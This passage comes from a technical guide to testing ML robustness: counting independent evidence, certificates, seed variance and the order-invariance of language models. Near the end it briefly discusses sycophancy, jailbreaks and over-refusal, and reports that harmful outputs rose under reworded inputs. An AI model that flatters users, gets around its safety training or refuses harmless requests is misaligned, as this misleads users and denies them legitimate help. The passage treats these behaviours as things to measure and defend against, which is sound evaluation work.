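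An encoded symmetry can make the bound much more useful. If every original scan is upright and every new one is on its side, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1 and there is no useful bound. But if the network and the correct answer are both exactly invariant to rotation, the evaluator can instead measure the distance between the two distributions of orbits, which here is 0. If the mix of adults and children also changes as before, the distance is 0.32 rather than 1.

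Other certificates with similar names do not cover distribution shifts. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use verification tools to bound how much the trained network could change if someone replaced examples in its training set. From this they derive a bound on the expected gap between training error and error on new inputs, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

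### Carry a statistical certificate around an orbit

For a world model, the property to certify may be how many steps ahead its predictions stay within a tolerance. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, another small-scale preprint by Wang, calls this number the trust horizon. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the model's typical one-step error and how fast small errors grow. Use them to predict the error after each number of steps, and so the horizon.
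2. Compare the predicted horizon with the true one in a series of held-out trials. For each trial, find the smallest multiplier, at least 1, that would have kept the predicted horizon from being too long when applied to the predicted errors.
3. Choose a multiplier large enough for the required share of trials, say 95%, and apply it from then on.

For example, if the error grows by 0.01 per step and the tolerance is 0.05, the predicted horizon is five steps. A multiplier of 1.25 reduces this to a certified horizon of four steps. In a new trial drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, the certified horizon is no longer than the true one with at least 95% probability.

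If the model and the world are both exactly symmetric, the certificate holds at every orientation or fails at every one, so the 5% risk of failure covers them all. Without the symmetry, an evaluator might calibrate separately at 36 angles, each with its own 5% risk. Those risks could add up to more than 100%, which would leave no guarantee for all the angles together.

Whether this saves work depends on the task. In a round two-dimensional arena, ordinary and augmented models also passed at every orientation after calibration in one sector. On a three-dimensional task with objects on a table, the equivariant model again passed after calibration in one sector, but one ordinary model's certificate was too optimistic in 40% of checks. Calibrating that model in four sectors reduced this to 11%. Another ordinary model passed, but with shorter certified horizons. The three-dimensional test used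 only rotations about the vertical axis, because gravity breaks the symmetry for other rotations.

None of the 50 main trials had too long a certified horizon, which puts the failure rate below 5.8% at 95% confidence. Wang had already removed 25 of the original 75 trials under stability and reproducibility rules set in advance, so the result does not cover models that fail those rules. The certified horizons were also short, at most eight steps. The trained models were not exactly symmetric, and their errors varied by up to 4.1% around an orbit. The preprint gives a formula for an extra margin to cover this variation.

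### A certified answer can be wrong

The certified rates for images include only images that the network classifies correctly. Researchers can check this because they have the labels, but nobody has them once the network is in use, and a wrong answer can also have a certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a useless classifier that favours the same class with probability 0.75 at every input. With noise of 0.5, it would have a certified radius of 0.34 everywhere.

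An attacker can even use certification to guarantee a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that an image designed to fool a network will keep fooling it across a range of geometric transformations.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Developers who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other protections. An attacker who can see the certificates also knows which nearby inputs to skip. The certified family of transformations may not match the threat, since a limit on pixel changes is unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. A developer who reports a certified radius for a camera system should therefore have to explain which physical events stay within it.

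If an attacker stays within the certified limit, the prediction cannot change, so a certificate does rule something out. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they also argue that the only reliable information a certificate now gives is its absence. Even that is less reliable than they suggest, because a missing certificate may only mean that the method was too loose, as the twelve digits that failed with six-degree pieces show.

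A certificate for a range of transformations establishes more than a test score can. Suppose a radiologist confirms the network's answer on an upright scan, and an evaluator then tests the network on that scan at each of the 61 whole-degree rotations from −30 to 30. The network could answer correctly at all 61 and still be wrong at 12.4 degrees. A certificate for the whole range rules out that error, provided the diagnosis doesn't depend on the angle. The certificate doesn't cover a rotation of 31 degrees, a blurred copy or the next patient's scan.

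## Compose the test suite and state what it shows

An evaluator needs a sample of future patients to draw any conclusions about them, and an exact symmetry changes how many independent tests that sample contains.

### Count orbits instead of images

Suppose an evaluator rotates each of 50 images into 20 positions, tests the network on all 1,000 and finds no failures. If the tests were independent and the failure rate were p, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − p)^1000. This drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.3%, so the evaluator could rule out failure rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence.

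But if the network and the correct answer are both exactly invariant to these rotations, an image that passes in one position can't fail in the other 19. So the suite contains only 50 independent tests, and (1 − p)^50 drops below 5% only when p exceeds 5.8%.

| Independent inputs, all passed | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
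| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A likelihood calculation leads to the same conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a vendor's research lab, measures the evidence in a result by comparing its probability under two hypotheses. If the hypotheses are failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a new image passes with probability 0.99 under the first and 0.995 under the second, so a pass slightly favours the second. Once that image has passed, a rotated copy is certain to pass under both hypotheses, so its pass adds no evidence. Passes on 50 clean images reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only 1.3, whereas passes on 1,000 independent images would reduce them by a factor of about 150.

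Failure counts need the same correction. If one of the 50 images fails, it fails in every position, and the developer reports 20 failures in 1,000 tests. The estimated failure rate is 2% whether the developer counts images or tests, but the upper limit is 9.1%, compared with 2.9% if the 1,000 tests were independent.

One input per orbit is therefore enough, so the evaluator could use the other 950 runs for new images. This would lower the limit to 0.3% at every encoded rotation, but it takes more work than rotating old images because someone has to label the new ones. An easier option is to run the same 50 images under 19 other conditions, such as blur or dim light. This leaves the limit at 5.8% but extends it to those conditions. The evaluator should keep a few rotated copies in the suite to check the implementation and report their results separately.

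When the invariance is learned or inexact, a rotated copy adds some information. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the approximation that N results in groups of m, with correlation ρ inside each group, are equivalent to about N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results. For 600 segments of brain recordings in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.6, that is about 48. The 1,000 rotated images, also in groups of 20, would be equivalent to about 81 independent results at the same correlation, and 50 at a correlation of 1.

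If every test passes, however, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ, because every score is the same. The evaluator can still safely use 50, the number of images, as the sample size. Suppose an image fails at a randomly chosen rotation with probability q. It passes 20 such rotations with probability (1 − q)^20, which is at most 1 − q. Averaged over images, this probability is at most 1 − p, so the chance that all 50 images pass is at most (1 − p)^50. The 5.8% limit therefore holds whatever the correlation, as long as the evaluator drew the images independently and the rotations are as common in the test as in use.

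The originals may not be independent either. Fifty scans from ten patients provide as much evidence about new patients as ten independent scans, possibly a little more. The clearest example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is a test of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. Accounting for the grouping of translations by problem nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 answers provided about as much information as 700 independent ones.

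### What passing ten families shows about the eleventh

The table also applies to whole transformation families. If a network passes ten families drawn at random from some population, at most 26% of that population fails, at 95% confidence. The network would have to pass 29 families to lower that limit to 10%, and 59 to lower it to 5%. The evaluator needs to define failure, such as accuracy below 90% at a stated transformation strength, and test enough images in each family to determine whether the network fails.

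Drawing families at random is the difficult part, but it is possible if someone first lists the population. If ten families are drawn at random from a list of 40 and all ten pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 40 fail. This bound does not cover families missing from the list. It also does not limit the share of inputs that fail, because a single failing family, such as fog, could occur every morning.

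In practice, researchers choose families because they are easy to simulate or because earlier researchers used them. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), for example, tests object detectors on a fixed list of 15 corruptions, including fog, frost, pixelation and several blurs, each at five strengths. A developer whose detector passed all 75 conditions might claim that at most 4% of conditions cause failure. Counting the 15 families instead would raise that limit to 18%. Neither figure is justified, because nobody drew the list at random and several of the corruptions are similar to each other.

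Such choices can hide whole classes of error. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of testing only on well-lit photographs of animals, which reveals some weaknesses but misses those that appear only in the dark. It also explains why stress testing, a technique borrowed from engineering, doesn't help. Engineers can stress a machine part until it breaks and infer how long it will last in normal use, but only if they know why it breaks. A vision network probably has many interacting causes of failure, so passing a severe blur test gives little assurance about light fog.

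Results on simulated corruptions can mislead. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting a network's accuracy on new images without labels, using 1,444 trained networks and 29 datasets. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions, which earlier researchers had mostly used to test them, but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations. These results concern the prediction methods, but anyone who tests a detector on simulated fog and makes a claim about real weather could make the same mistake.

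### Equal scores can hide different networks

The bump argument showed that two networks can agree on every test input and disagree elsewhere. Ordinary training also produces such pairs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. The random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, may affect which network the developer gets.

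The simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. For instance, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first case and about 40% in the second.

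They then trained 50 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and tested them on images corrupted at the highest strength.

| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

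The networks' scores on the original images were only weakly related to their scores on the corrupted ones, so choosing the best of the 50 on the ordinary test would not have found the one that handled pixelation best. The same thing happened with ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetics. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training, and two networks whose confidence was about equally reliable on familiar cameras differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

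A small gap between training runs on an ordinary test can be noise even when the networks show real differences under stress. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that differences in ordinary test scores between runs look much like what independent random errors would produce. D'Amour and colleagues found this too for the original ImageNet images. But on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, their networks differed by more than random errors would explain.

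Later experiments support this. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times from identical starting weights, using different random seeds. On held-out recordings like those in training, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the network with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest. Larger and more varied training sets reduced the seed's influence on most of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers, but did not remove it.

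Certified results also vary between networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, all about 99.5% accurate. At one limit on pixel changes, a verifier certified an average of 54% of images per network, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The study used only 100 images. The verifier also had a five-minute time limit per image, so part of the variation may reflect how hard the networks were to verify. Either way, one network's certified rate is a poor predictor of another's.

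The evaluator should therefore report every measured or certified result as applying only to the set of trained weights it was obtained for. To make a claim about the training procedure, the developer has to retrain several times and treat each network as one observation. If ten retrained networks all pass, up to 26% of future ones might still fail. Variation between seeds also raises the evidence needed to call one design better than another, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates by how much. An encoded symmetry is the exception, because it survives retraining.

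### Build the suite in order

In a hypothetical warehouse, a ceiling camera looks straight down, and a network decides whether a person is in the path of a robot. If so, the robot stops. The network runs on the square image in all four quarter-turn positions and averages the scores, so it is invariant to quarter turns.

The evaluator first lists the changes that could happen in use, drawing on the site's shift schedules, maintenance records and accident reports, and only then looks at which of them the software can simulate. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) separates two kinds of change for a system that locates an aircraft on a runway. The aircraft's sideways offset and heading should change the output, while the time of day and the choice of runway should not. In the warehouse, the output must change when a person steps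 into the robot's path, but not when a lamp dims.

**Mark each change as encoded, certified, tested or untested.** For the detector, part of the list might look like this:

| Change | Mark |
|---|---|
| Camera remounted a quarter turn round | Encoded |
| Brightness up to 10% higher or lower | Certified for 270 of 300 photographs |
| Motion blur, dust and eight other conditions | Tested at stated strengths |
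| Condensation on the lens | Untested |
| Night shift | Untested |

The 30 photographs without a brightness certificate have not failed, but the evaluator has to rely on tests for them.

**The evaluator should decide what counts as a pass before running any tests.** Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, so the evaluator should also compare the network's answer for each altered image with its answer for the original, and break the results down by group, such as workers with and without reflective vests.

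Zacher and Lienkamp (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility*, provide a good example of such a test suite. Their neural networks predict how a proposed bus network would improve people's access to jobs and shops, replacing a slow exact calculation. They altered the proposals in ways with a known effect. For example, removing the links to a bus stop should eliminate its benefit. They confirmed most of these expectations with the exact calculation or a direct argument before attributing violations to the neural network, and they fixed the pass marks in advance. They also excluded cases where the neural network's response was too weak to score, instead of counting them as passes. In one test, only 30% to 56% of the eligible cases could be scored, which a pass rate alone would not show.

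**Held-out test families**. Without special training, the bus networks predicted better than a rule that always forecast no change, but they passed the disconnected-stop test in under 1% of cases. Adding disconnected stops to the training data raised this to 88% in one design and improved ordinary predictions too. The developer should make such repairs, but once a test family has been used in training, it no longer tests how the network handles a change it has never seen. Someone outside the development team should therefore keep a few families back and use them only once.

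A repair can also worsen results on other tests. When Zacher and Lienkamp added examples of routes cut short, the networks still failed the test for cut-short routes more than 99% of the time, and their pass rate on the disconnected-stop test fell from 88% to 59%. Retraining alone can change pass rates as much. In another test, where a much fainter bus route should produce a much smaller benefit, ten networks trained the same way from different starting weights had pass rates between 9% and 98.5%. So the evaluator has to rerun the whole suite after every repair.

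The test suite should also cover combinations of conditions. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the evaluator has to choose among them, as with certificates. Valentin suggests withholding random combinations from the training data and testing on those. For example, if a network was trained on dim images without blur and blurred images in good light, testing it on dim, blurred images shows whether it can handle both at once.

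An encoded transformation reduces this work, but the order of events matters. Rotating a blurred image by a quarter turn doesn't change the detector's answer, so that combination needs no separate test. But if a technician remounts the camera a quarter turn round and the new mount makes it shake sideways, the rotation comes before the blur. The result is the same as blurring the original image up and down and then rotating it, so by invariance the detector gives the same answer as it does on the original image blurred up and down. A suite with only sideways blur would miss this case, so it also needs up-and-down blur.

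**The site should monitor for changes outside the list.** Software can flag unusual images while the system runs, but Valentin warns that simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar images overlapping scores. Predicting accuracy from unlabelled images is no substitute, given what Yu and colleagues found about natural shifts. Having people label a random sample of live images is more reliable. If they check 299 independent images containing people each month and find no misses, the miss rate that month was probably below 1%. Any new condition they notice goes on the list as untested, and the site needs a rule for what the robot does until someone tests it.

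### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It gives no figure for "appropriate", so a developer has to argue for one. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is narrower and describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. A certificate for one transformation family fits that standard well but covers only part of what Article 15 requires.

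Aviation regulators started with how the system is built. Valentin describes early documents from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a 2020 roadmap and a first guidance paper from 2021, whose main components include assurance of the learning process and the dataset, explainability, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A 2019 report by eleven car companies adds the requirement to specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The changes listed in the previous steps are a natural starting point for that specification.

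No regulator can obtain a direct proof that a network will do well on all future data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* and certify a proxy, which measures how stable the training error is when the weights change slightly. An evaluator who receives a "certificate of generalisation" should ask which quantity it covers. Official texts also change, so a developer who claims to comply with one should give its edition and effective date.

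### A claim for the warehouse detector

The developer has 300 day-shift photographs of 40 randomly chosen workers, each with a person in the robot's path. The detector missed nobody in any of the four quarter-turn positions, which makes 1,200 tests. It also missed nobody when the developer applied each of the ten conditions to every photograph. The developer writes:

> The detector is rotation-invariant. It passed 1,200 tests without a miss, so it misses fewer than 0.3% of people. It is certified against changes in lighting. It passed tests with ten kinds of image corruption, so it will cope with new conditions. Future versions will use the same design and be equally safe.

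Every sentence needs correcting.

1. *"The detector is rotation-invariant."* **Corrected:** turning the whole image by a quarter turn never changes the answer. The design guarantees nothing for a turn of 30 degrees. It also doesn't cover a worker who turns while the shelves stay where they are, because that image lies on a different orbit.

2. *"It misses fewer than 0.3% of people."* **Corrected:** on day shifts at this site, the detector misses at most 7.2% of workers in the robot's path, at 95% confidence. The 1,200 tests contain 300 photographs, and the photographs contain 40 workers. If the detector has trouble with one worker's clothing, it may miss that worker every time, so only the 40 workers count as independent evidence about new ones. To get the limit down to 1%, the developer would need 299 workers.

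3. *"It is certified against changes in lighting."* **Corrected:** for 270 of the 300 photographs, no uniform brightness change of up to 10% alters the answer. The verifier reached no conclusion on the other 30. Shadows and flickering lamps are different families, and a new photograph has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it.

4. *"It will cope with new conditions."* **Corrected:** the 7.2% limit also covers the ten listed conditions at the tested strengths. Since no photograph failed in any of them, the same calculation limits the share of cases missed in at least one. The developer has no evidence about condensation, night shifts or anything not on the list. Even the weak 26% limit on failing families is unavailable, because the developer picked the ten.

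5. *"Future versions will be equally safe."* **Corrected:** these results apply to the tested weights. If a new version keeps the four-way average, it keeps the invariance to quarter turns, subject to a check of the code. The developer has to repeat everything else.

The developer also did not test for false alarms. Every photograph had a person in the robot's path, so a detector that always stopped the robot would have passed all 1,200 tests.

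## Apply the method to language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. People can phrase the same request in many ways, and a developer may claim that the model answers every phrasing alike. For most of these variations, no known architecture can guarantee this, so the claim depends on invariance learned in training.

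### Rewording is not a group

Software can combine rotations and undo them exactly. Rewording is different, as three versions of an instruction show:

1. Take one tablet with food.
2. Take one tablet at mealtimes.
3. Take one tablet at every meal.

A reader might accept each step as harmless, but the first version suggests one tablet a day and the last suggests three. A model that is exactly invariant to each step must give the first and last versions the same output, because f(1) = f(2) and f(2) = f(3). Small changes of meaning add up, so a developer who encoded every acceptable rewording would force the same answer on texts that need different ones.

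Translation cannot always be undone. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a sentence about a woman may come back from Turkish as a sentence about a man. Added context is harder still, because whether it matters depends on the question. "My daughter is four" doesn't affect the answer to a question about train times, but it does affect the answer to one about doses. Someone has to judge, for each question, whether a change preserves the meaning.

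The possible reorderings of a list form a group. Four answer options have 24 possible orders, and any reordering can be undone. Invariance to reordering is the clearest example of an invariance that a developer can build into a language model.

### Make the model indifferent to order

At each layer, a transformer updates a token by adding up information from other tokens, with weights that the network calculates. The sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect of order to position codes, which mark where each token stands, and the causal mask, which stops a token from using anything that comes after it.

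*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which starts every option at the same position and blocks attention between options. Suppose a prompt consists of a question, the options "Paris" and "Rome", and the word "Answer", each treated as one token.

| Token | Ordinary position | Uses, besides itself | Set-based position | Uses, besides itself |
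|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | nothing | 1 | nothing |
| Paris | 2 | question | 2 | question |
| Rome | 3 | question, Paris | 2 | question |
| Answer | 4 | all three | 3 | all three |

In the ordinary model, swapping the options moves "Rome" to position 2, where it can no longer attend to "Paris", so the network computes something different for "Rome". With Set-Based Prompting, the position of "Rome" and the tokens it attends to stay the same. The "Answer" token adds the same terms in a different order, which gives the same sum. This holds at every layer and for any weights, so the output can't depend on the order of the options. If the options differ in length, the text after them starts at the position after the end of the longest one.

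Hiding the options from each other can be essential. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) removes the causal mask from the prompt, so each token can also use later ones. If the options shared positions but were not hidden from each other, the network would have an unwanted invariance and could not distinguish the pair "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great". In one experiment, hiding the options from each other raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 51.3% to 57.8%.

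### What order invariance costs

McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied their method to existing models without retraining them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, they compared the method's accuracy with the model's normal accuracy under each of the 24 possible orders of the options. For Llama 2 models, the method's accuracy was within or above the middle half of the 24 results. For Llama 3, it was about as low as the result for the worst order. They suggest that the model loses information because it can't compare options while processing them, and that the altered positions are unlike anything in its training. The method therefore removes sensitivity to option order but introduces a distribution shift.

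Training on the new format helps with the right loss function. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of the small model Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions in this format. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark they had not used in training, the retrained models scored higher than the original models would have even if a question counted as correct when they got it right in either of two orders. The gain required a loss function that pushes the right answer's score above the best wrong answer's by a set margin, and training with the standard loss reduced accuracy.

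Egressy and Stühmer also retrained their models and compared them with ordinary models that had the same training. The table shows their results for Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Average over all orders | Right in every order | Runs for four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3% | 26.9% | 1 |
| Ordinary, majority vote over all orders | about 60% | about 60% | 24 |
| Set-LLM | 65.0% | 65.0% | 1 |

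The ordinary model's average accuracy doesn't show how often its answer depends on the order. Set-LLM had the higher average in 18 of 20 comparisons across five models and four benchmarks, so built-in invariance usually did not reduce accuracy once the model had been trained for it.

A majority vote over every order needs no new architecture, but 20 documents have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Cycling the options through every position takes only as many runs as there are options. As with averaging over quarter turns, the guarantee then covers only the orders in that cycle, which for A, B, C excludes A, C, B.

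Egressy and Stühmer had to evaluate their models with 32-bit numbers, because rounding differences at lower precision built up from layer to layer and broke the exact invariance.

### Let the documents interact

Hiding is a poor solution when the model has to compare documents. In PINE, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, documents can use information from each other, and the network assigns their positions by content. For each document, it proceeds as follows:

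1. Score the importance of every other document to this one, using attention without position codes.
2. Put this document last and the others before it, with the most important nearest.
3. Calculate the attention using these positions.

The scores don't depend on the original order, so neither do the positions. This is a form of canonicalisation, and it probably shares the weakness of rotating an object by its farthest point. If two documents have nearly equal scores, rewording one slightly could swap their positions.

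PINE needs no retraining. Wang and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, where a model judges which of two responses is better. These are the accuracies on reasoning problems, with the average of the two fixed orders added.

| Judge | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Random order, as reported | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
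| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 percentage points over a random order in most cases. But a random order should score about halfway between the two fixed orders, and three of the four judges scored lower with it than with either fixed order. Compared with the average of the two fixed orders, PINE gains almost nothing for the smallest judge and 3.5 to 5 points for two others, and it loses nearly 7 points for Qwen 1.5 72B. The claim that PINE improves accuracy depends on these figures, though the proof of its order invariance doesn't.

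When Llama 3 70B answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing on judging tasks and eight times as long with 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues had not optimised the code.

### What the order guarantee leaves out

Rewording an option moves the prompt to a different orbit, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the model will give the same answer. The same is true of translating the question, adding a fifth option or reordering the sentences inside a document.

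Numbering the options also removes the guarantee. "1. Paris, 2. Rome" and "1. Rome, 2. Paris" contain different numbered options, so they are not reorderings of the same list. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbers improved accuracy, probably because models see numbered options in training. A developer has to give up this gain to keep the guarantee.

The order of answer options or documents sometimes matters. An option such as "both of the above" changes meaning when it moves. If a hospital gives a model two versions of a procedure, with the newer one last, an order-invariant model can't use their order to identify which is in force. The hospital would have to put a date in each document.

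### Learned invariance to order

Most deployed models have no built-in order invariance. One way to learn it would be to put reordered items back into a standard order, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) shows that the causal mask prevents this. Removing the mask raised accuracy on that task from chance to nearly perfect. Models can still become less sensitive to order in other ways.

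Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how far recent models have come. They placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
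|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only in English would badly underestimate its sensitivity to order in Chinese. As with images, learned invariance may not carry over to different inputs. A model with exact order invariance would have a gap of zero in every language.

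The gap also depends on the prompt. Adding five worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's English gap from 3.6 to 8.1 points. Li and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are "nearly immune" to position bias, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which already had a small gap without the extra reasoning.

Because the gap compares average accuracies, an evaluator should also count the questions on which the chosen option changes.

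### Compare answers to paired questions

An evaluator can test how rewording or a change of context affects a model by asking the same question in two versions and comparing the answers. This is metamorphic testing, which Zacher and Lienkamp used on bus networks. It can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer.

Suppose a model answers two versions of each of 100 problems, and its answers differ on 20 of the problems. If each problem has one correct answer, at most one answer in each differing pair can be right. At least 20 of the 200 answers are therefore wrong, an error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because the test can't detect when the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

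The calculation also assumes that the two versions have the same answer. If a reviewer finds that rewording changed the meaning in 8 of the 20 differing pairs, only 12 errors are certain. Reviewers should also check some of the matching pairs, since a model that gives the same answer to questions with different meanings may be ignoring an important difference.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied this idea to seven models and 19 problems in science, mathematics and economics. They used eight versions of each problem:

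- the original, a paraphrase, and one with the facts in a different order
- a longer version and a shorter one
- one framed as an academic exercise and one as a business task
- a "contrastive" version, which adds a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception.

They scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, using a program that turns text into a list of numbers. A response counted as stable if its score changed by less than 0.05.

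| Model | Average score | Average change | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that smaller models are steadier within a family. This is true of Qwen3, but the larger gpt-oss model is steadier on both measures, and the two measures disagree about Hermes. The safer conclusion is that size doesn't predict stability in this sample.

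The effect also depended on the kind of change. Academic and business framing made little difference to most models, but reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.17 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.27. The contrastive version lowered every model's score by 0.09 to 0.45. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't strictly preserve meaning, so these drops show distraction but not necessarily a failure of invariance.

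Their measure has serious limits as support for a safety claim. Two solutions that differ only in the final number could get almost the same similarity score, while two correct solutions in different words could get quite different ones. Comparing final answers would avoid this problem and would not need a reference solution. They also ran each version only once, with a setting that makes the output partly random, so some of the changes could be chance. An evaluator should ask the unaltered question several times to measure how much the answers vary anyway. Finally, they limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length.

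### Train on one cue and test on another

Developers can also use paired prompts in training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses them to encourage a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The model generates the target responses itself, so developers don't have to write them or replace them when they go out of date.

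The paper compares two versions of the method. Matching the model's outputs gave a stronger defence against jailbreaks, while matching its activations (the values computed inside the network) barely changed how often it refused harmless requests. An evaluator should measure both jailbreak resistance and refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request is also invariant to every cue.

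Consistency training offers a direct way to test whether learned invariance spreads beyond the transformations in the training data. The developer trains the model to ignore one cue and tests it on another. The comparison should include a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. In this invented example, the figures are the share of answers that each cue changes:

| Cue | Before | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
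|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer (trained) | 40% | 38% | 5% |
| Every worked example has the answer B (held out) | 30% | 28% | 24% |

Compared with ordinary training, consistency training reduces the effect of the trained cue by 33 percentage points and that of the held-out cue by only 4. The developer could claim that the model mostly ignores users' wrong suggestions, but not that it ignores irrelevant cues in general. If the held-out cue's effect after consistency training were only 6%, the invariance would have spread to that cue, but a claim about other cues would still require testing a wider sample of them.

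The test should also include cues that the model should respond to. For example, the model should change its answer if a user points out a real mistake in its arithmetic. Training it to disregard users' suggestions could also make it less likely to accept valid corrections, much as image networks can learn to ignore features that matter.

Safe behaviour needs to be measured separately from task skill. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found in a controlled setting that safe behaviour can carry over less well than task skill when inputs change form. Harmful answers from Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its task performance mostly held up.

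### Moral principles as equivariances

A more ambitious proposal is to build moral principles into language models as equivariances. Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague called Colin who is embezzling money. If the user changes the name to Ahmed, equivariance requires the advice to stay the same except for the name.

The advantage is that a correction made for one name would carry over to others. If a developer trained the model to give better advice about Colin, its advice about Ahmed would improve in the same way, without more training data. Paired tests could check this only for the names they included.

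For names, the idea is feasible, because swapping names on a fixed list does form a group. Software could replace each name with "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, in order of appearance, and restore the names in the answer. This form of canonicalisation would give exact equivariance as long as the software found every name, but the software could miss a misspelt name or confuse the name Rose with the flower. Other details, such as a pronoun or a place of worship, might still reveal the gender or religion that the name would have suggested.

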